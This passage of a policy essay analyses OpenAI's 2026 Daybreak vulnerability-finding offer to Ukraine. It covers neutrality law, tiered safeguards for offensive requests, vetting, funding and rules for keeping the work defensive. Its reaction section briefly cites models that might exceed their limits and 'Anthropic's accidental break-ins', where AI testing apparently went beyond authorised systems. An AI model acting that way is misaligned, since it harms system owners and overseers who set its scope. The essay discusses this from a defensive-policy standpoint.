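A commercial traffic filter raises little difficulty under these rules. It helps messages reach a website, and even if that does not count as communication, a private seller of the service is in no worse a position than a private seller of arms. Starlink resembles the wireless equipment covered by Article 8, but government payment makes it harder to classify, because Poland has bought thousands of terminals for Ukraine and a terminal used to steer drones might count as war material. The 1907 texts also do not address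 a company that lets one army use its network and blocks the other. Article 9 covers restrictions that the neutral state imposes, so it may not cover SpaceX's own choice.

Article 8 is a poor fit for a model that helps prepare an attack, because the model writes the exploit, while a cable only carries a message that someone else wrote. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* interprets the article broadly and suggests that a neutral state need not stop even a cyber weapon from passing through its public networks. That interpretation doesn't obviously extend to making the weapon. Hosted access to a model that builds exploits is therefore closer to an arms sale, which a private company may still make without breaching its government's neutrality.

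The exemption for private sales becomes harder to rely on when the government chooses the buyers. If officials approve each recipient, as they reportedly did for GPT-5.6, Russia could argue that the state itself is supplying the tool. Some scholars say modern export licensing has already blurred the line between public and private arms supplies. Greater public control would make early access more accountable at home, but if Russia's argument is accepted, it would also provoke other states more.

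This may matter less for Ukraine than it seems. The United States and many other countries openly sent it weapons from their own stocks. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued in 2022 that states may help the victim of an illegal war without becoming parties to it, and the Defense Department's manual recognises a similar idea called qualified neutrality. Other lawyers doubt that enough states have accepted this idea to make it settled law. A developer could rely on the idea more comfortably in Ukraine's case than in a war where states disagree about who the aggressor is.

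## OpenAI's 2026 offer to Ukraine

On 23 September 2026 OpenAI offered Ukraine's government a model that finds software flaws. Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX had helped the same government in 2022. OpenAI said it would give Ukraine access to its Daybreak programme "to support the cyber defense of civilian infrastructure". OpenAI's partner is the Ministry of Digital Transformation, whose head had launched the IT Army in 2022. Ukrainian teams would get tools to find vulnerabilities and to develop and test fixes more quickly.

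Glavcom's *OpenAI надасть Україні безкоштовний ШІ для захисту від кібератак*, a Ukrainian news report that draws on OpenAI and the BBC, adds that access is free for verified teams and comes with training and technical support. The teams may also use Daybreak to examine suspicious activity, rank threats and respond to incidents on systems they are authorized to work on.

Ukrainian staff decide which code to search and what to do with the results, so OpenAI is offering tools rather than a protective service. Ukraine has clearly consented, since Dmytro Kushneruk, its consul general in San Francisco, announced the offer with Sasha Baker of OpenAI. The US government's role is less clear, because OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes the offer without mentioning any US approval.

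### What Ukraine probably received

Stan's *OpenAI opens its Daybreak cyber defence programme to Ukraine* (2026) cites a BBC report that the deal includes GPT-5.6 Sol. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, adds that Daybreak's version of the model has looser restrictions. These reports fit Daybreak Blue, which combines general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders and limits Red to "trusted customer partners", according to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*. Ukraine therefore probably started on Blue, though some of the teams could have Red.

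The tier matters because GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue still refuses nearly all requests for advanced attack work, while the model available through Red answers most of them. On Blue, a Ukrainian team could find the overflow in the photo-upload program and check the patch, but would rarely get help breaking past a login page. This limit comes from the safeguards, as the model itself is capable of carrying out attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

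The Insider notes that the public had been able to use GPT-5.6 Sol since July, and by September OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Sol, according to Channel 24's *OpenAI передає Україні секретну зброю на основі ШІ для захисту від кібератак*. By late November Blue covered that model too, so Ukraine may have it by now. On the reported terms, Ukraine gained looser safeguards, free use and training, but no head start on the model. The offer therefore counts as early access only in the sense that it carries fewer restrictions than general release. That makes it easier to defend than access to an unreleased model, but also less valuable.

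Neither OpenAI's update nor Glavcom's report specifies Ukraine's tier or the agencies on the teams. They also don't give an end date for the free access or explain how OpenAI monitors the requests.

They also leave open whether soldiers or intelligence officers may join the teams. "Civilian" describes the infrastructure that Ukraine may defend with Daybreak, not the people defending it. The programme has military users elsewhere. OpenAI counts defence and law-enforcement organisations among its approved customers, and its April plan for governments included national security missions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. NATO's communications agency has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in a month. At a NATO CCDCOE exercise in 2026, participants used Daybreak to build AI agents for cyber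 operations.

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has military aims. It says its WINWIN AI Center of Excellence will bring AI into the defence sector "to secure Ukraine's victory on the battlefield and in cyberspace". This doesn't show that anyone at the centre uses Daybreak, but OpenAI can't assume that a team is purely civilian just because the ministry vouches for it.

By the time of OpenAI's update, the ministry was using Daybreak. The company reports results for other European users but none for Ukraine. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have published fixes. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the offer has made any Ukrainian system safer, though Kyiv may have good reasons not to publish similar figures during a war.

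### Reactions to the offer

Jamie MacColl, who studies cyber security at RUSI, wasn't surprised by the offer. He told the BBC, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, that Western technology firms had been supporting Ukraine for some time, partly out of altruism and partly because they get very valuable data and intelligence from an active conflict. He expected Daybreak to be useful given the volume of Russian attacks, but noted that Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, such as Google.

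MacColl's view gives the argument from precedent some support, because he sees the offer as a continuation of the earlier help. But the continuity he describes is in who helps and why. The argument also depends on the help itself being similar, and a traffic filter contains nothing comparable to an exploit or an unpatched flaw.

His point about data suggests that OpenAI would also benefit from the offer. Microsoft could use what it learned from a wiper in Lviv to protect its other customers. OpenAI could learn how defenders under constant attack use its model and where the safeguards hinder them. It could also learn where Ukrainian systems are weak, unless the ministry uses an arrangement under which the company keeps no requests. A ministry that accepts free access should therefore ask what the provider may do with this information.

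Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence at the security firm Sophos, welcomed the offer. He described Ukraine's cyber defenders as very capable but heavily burdened, and thought any initiative that strengthened them could multiply their efforts. He and MacColl were both commenting on a new announcement, so they could judge only the offer's potential.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant was more cautious in *OpenAI передаст Украине доступ к системе кибербезопасности на основе ИИ*. It warned that a model checking infrastructure might misjudge its effect on an organisation's work or exceed its limits, and said people have to supervise it. Anthropic's accidental break-ins support that advice. In a hospital, even an authorised test could delay treatment if it overloaded the wrong server.

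### Contacts and vetting

In 2022, firms that already had contacts in Kyiv could deliver help quickly. OpenAI had Ukrainian connections too. The WINWIN EdTech Center was one of 12 winners of an OpenAI grant for work on safe AI in education, according to UNN's *Ukraine to receive grant from OpenAI for safe AI-assisted learning*. OpenAI's *Supporting independent journalism in Ukraine* describes hands-on help for ten Ukrainian news organisations. These ties may have made the September offer easier to arrange, but there is no direct evidence that they did, and they were with educators and journalists rather than the people who patch a power company's servers.

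Personal contacts also help less when the aid is model access. A Starlink terminal works for whoever switches it on, so SpaceX could deliver useful help within two days. OpenAI, however, has to check who is on each team and which systems they may test before it relaxes a model's safeguards. Ukrainian organisations valued having personal contacts they could reach through Signal and WhatsApp in emergencies, but an impostor could exploit the same informality to get an account.

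The lesson therefore applies only if the provider finishes vetting the teams before the emergency. If Ukraine's teams are already approved when the next large attack comes, OpenAI can quickly give them a newer model or more capacity. A team that first applies during the attack has to wait for the checks, even if its minister knows the company well.

### Staff time

CERT-UA, Ukraine's national incident response team, handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, or about 16 a day. They included attacks on hospital systems, energy and telecommunications. Many of the specialists who can deal with such attacks are also the people who could check a model's findings.

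Suppose a model flags 400 possible flaws and a specialist needs four hours to check each one. Checking them all would take 1,600 hours, or four weeks for ten people each working 40 hours a week. If the team spends half its time on incidents, the checking would take eight weeks, and writing patches would take more time after that.

The 2022 lesson that a recipient's staff capacity limits how much it benefits also applies here. It matters more than it did for traffic filtering, which needs little of the ministry's time once it is running. OpenAI's US pilot for local governments and water systems reflects this by pairing access with guided training and hands-on help to confirm findings and coordinate repairs. OpenAI's offer to Ukraine also includes training and support, but how much is unclear.

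Experience in Poland shows that using the models still takes skilled staff. CERT Polska, the country's incident response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik's network routers. The models sped up the analysis, but the team's researchers directed the search, tested the findings on real systems and verified their impact. They then coordinated disclosure with MikroTik and confirmed that its fixes stopped the attacks they had observed.

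False alarms may waste less of their time than cURL's experience suggests. According to OpenAI, ENISA and its partner agency CERT-EU used models from several developers to review 27 software projects, and maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible issues they assessed. That rate may not hold for the issues they had not yet assessed.

A model can also save staff time. Kushneruk told reporters that AI could help Ukrainian specialists read event logs, check code, list their systems and decide which vulnerabilities to deal with first. If it saved one hour on each of 16 daily incidents, it would free the equivalent of two eight-hour shifts a day. At least at first, that might help Ukraine more than a search that produces 400 new reports.

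### What happens in March

OpenAI launched Daybreak for Frontline Defenders on 3 September. It wants recipients to use the $1 billion of subsidised access within six months, by about 3 March 2027. The programme starts with the United States, and OpenAI said it intended to add partner countries within weeks. Glavcom links the Ukrainian offer to this programme but doesn't say whether the $1 billion covers the ministry's free access, which the ministry would need to know to plan next year's budget.

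In September 2022, seven months after the invasion, SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Starlink in Ukraine. Losing OpenAI's subsidy would do less immediate damage than losing Starlink service, because installed patches keep working, but it would still leave many repairs unfinished. At the slower repair rate used earlier, 10 per cent of the remaining flaws a month, about 59 per cent of the flaws found in late September would still be open five months later. At 25 per cent a month, about 24 per cent would remain open.

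Another year of free access would not by itself fix those flaws, because somebody also has to pay programmers to write and install the patches. The lesson about lasting funds therefore applies here too, but the money must cover repairs as well as access to the model. Access would still need some funding, because new code has to be checked. If a donor government can pay for only one of the two after March, it should pay to repair the flaws that the teams have already confirmed.

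### A second provider

Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink. It is in a better position with AI because it already has tools from Google, and its staff can give one model's findings to another. The ministry wouldn't have to rebuild its systems to change AI provider, as many organisations would to change cloud host.

Kushneruk described a similar precaution in Ukraine's mobile networks. If Russia attacks one operator, its customers can switch to another through national roaming, because the operators arranged this beforehand. The ministry would likewise have to get its teams approved by a second AI developer, and let them practise with that developer's tools, before it lost access to the first developer's.

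A choice among American developers also offers less protection than roaming among Ukrainian operators, because the Commerce Department could try to restrict OpenAI's and Google's models as it restricted Anthropic's in June. The lesson about depending on one provider still applies, but the backup must be outside the reach of the government that could cut off the main provider.

An open-weight model running on Ukraine's own machines would meet this condition, although it may be several months behind the best models. The WINWIN centre also plans a national language model and its own infrastructure, but a general model won't necessarily be good at finding software flaws.

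A missile could destroy a model hosted in Kyiv. According to Glavcom, a Russian attack damaged data centres there on 23 September, the day of OpenAI's announcement, and internet service failed in parts of the city. An outage like that would also cut users off from a model hosted abroad, such as in Virginia. Ukraine could keep copies in both Kyiv and a neighbouring country, as it learned to do with its land registers.

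### What "civilian defence" would have to mean

Kushneruk named the energy system, the railway and the mobile operator Kyivstar as examples of infrastructure under attack. Soldiers also rely on electricity, trains and phones. If "civilian defence" meant that only civilians could benefit, the ministry couldn't use Daybreak on any of these systems.

Shared software makes such a rule even less workable. Suppose a hospital in Kharkiv, a Ukrainian army brigade and a company in Russia all use MikroTik routers. If a Ukrainian team finds a flaw while checking the hospital's router, MikroTik's update will protect the brigade and the Russian company too. Stopping them from benefiting would mean leaving the hospital unprotected.

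OpenAI could instead require everyone on the teams to work for a civilian agency. This rule would be useful, but a civil servant could still email a finding to an intelligence service. OpenAI could also limit the teams to civilian systems, but a flaw they find in the hospital's router might also let them into every other router of that model.

The offer stays defensive only if the teams also handle their findings in a defensive way. In practice, a Ukrainian team would have to follow rules like these:

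1. It lists the civilian systems it will search and tests no others.
2. It promptly reports every flaw in outside software to the software's maker, even if Russian customers will get the patch.
3. Until the patch comes out, it gives the army and the intelligence services only the advice they need to protect their own systems, such as which traffic to block, and no exploit.
4. It deletes any working exploit once a test has shown that the patch works.

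OpenAI could partly check compliance with the first two rules. If it kept the team's requests, it could see which systems they named and compare the flaws the model found with those that vendors later announced. It would have to trust the ministry on the other two rules, because an email to an intelligence service or an exploit on a laptop would not pass through OpenAI's servers.

These rules allow an army brigade to benefit from a repair but forbid a civilian ministry to hand an exploit to a hacking unit. This works better than dividing cases by who owns the equipment, because a patch on a brigade's router gives nobody a way into a Russian network, while an unreported flaw in a hospital's router might. Some of the permitted work would still help the Ukrainian war effort, as cloud hosting did in 2022.

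The second rule is the most demanding for Ukraine, because its hackers would lose a way into Russian networks each time a vendor patched a flaw. OpenAI should get Kyiv to agree to the rule before the teams begin searching, because ending their access later would not force anyone to report a flaw they had kept secret.
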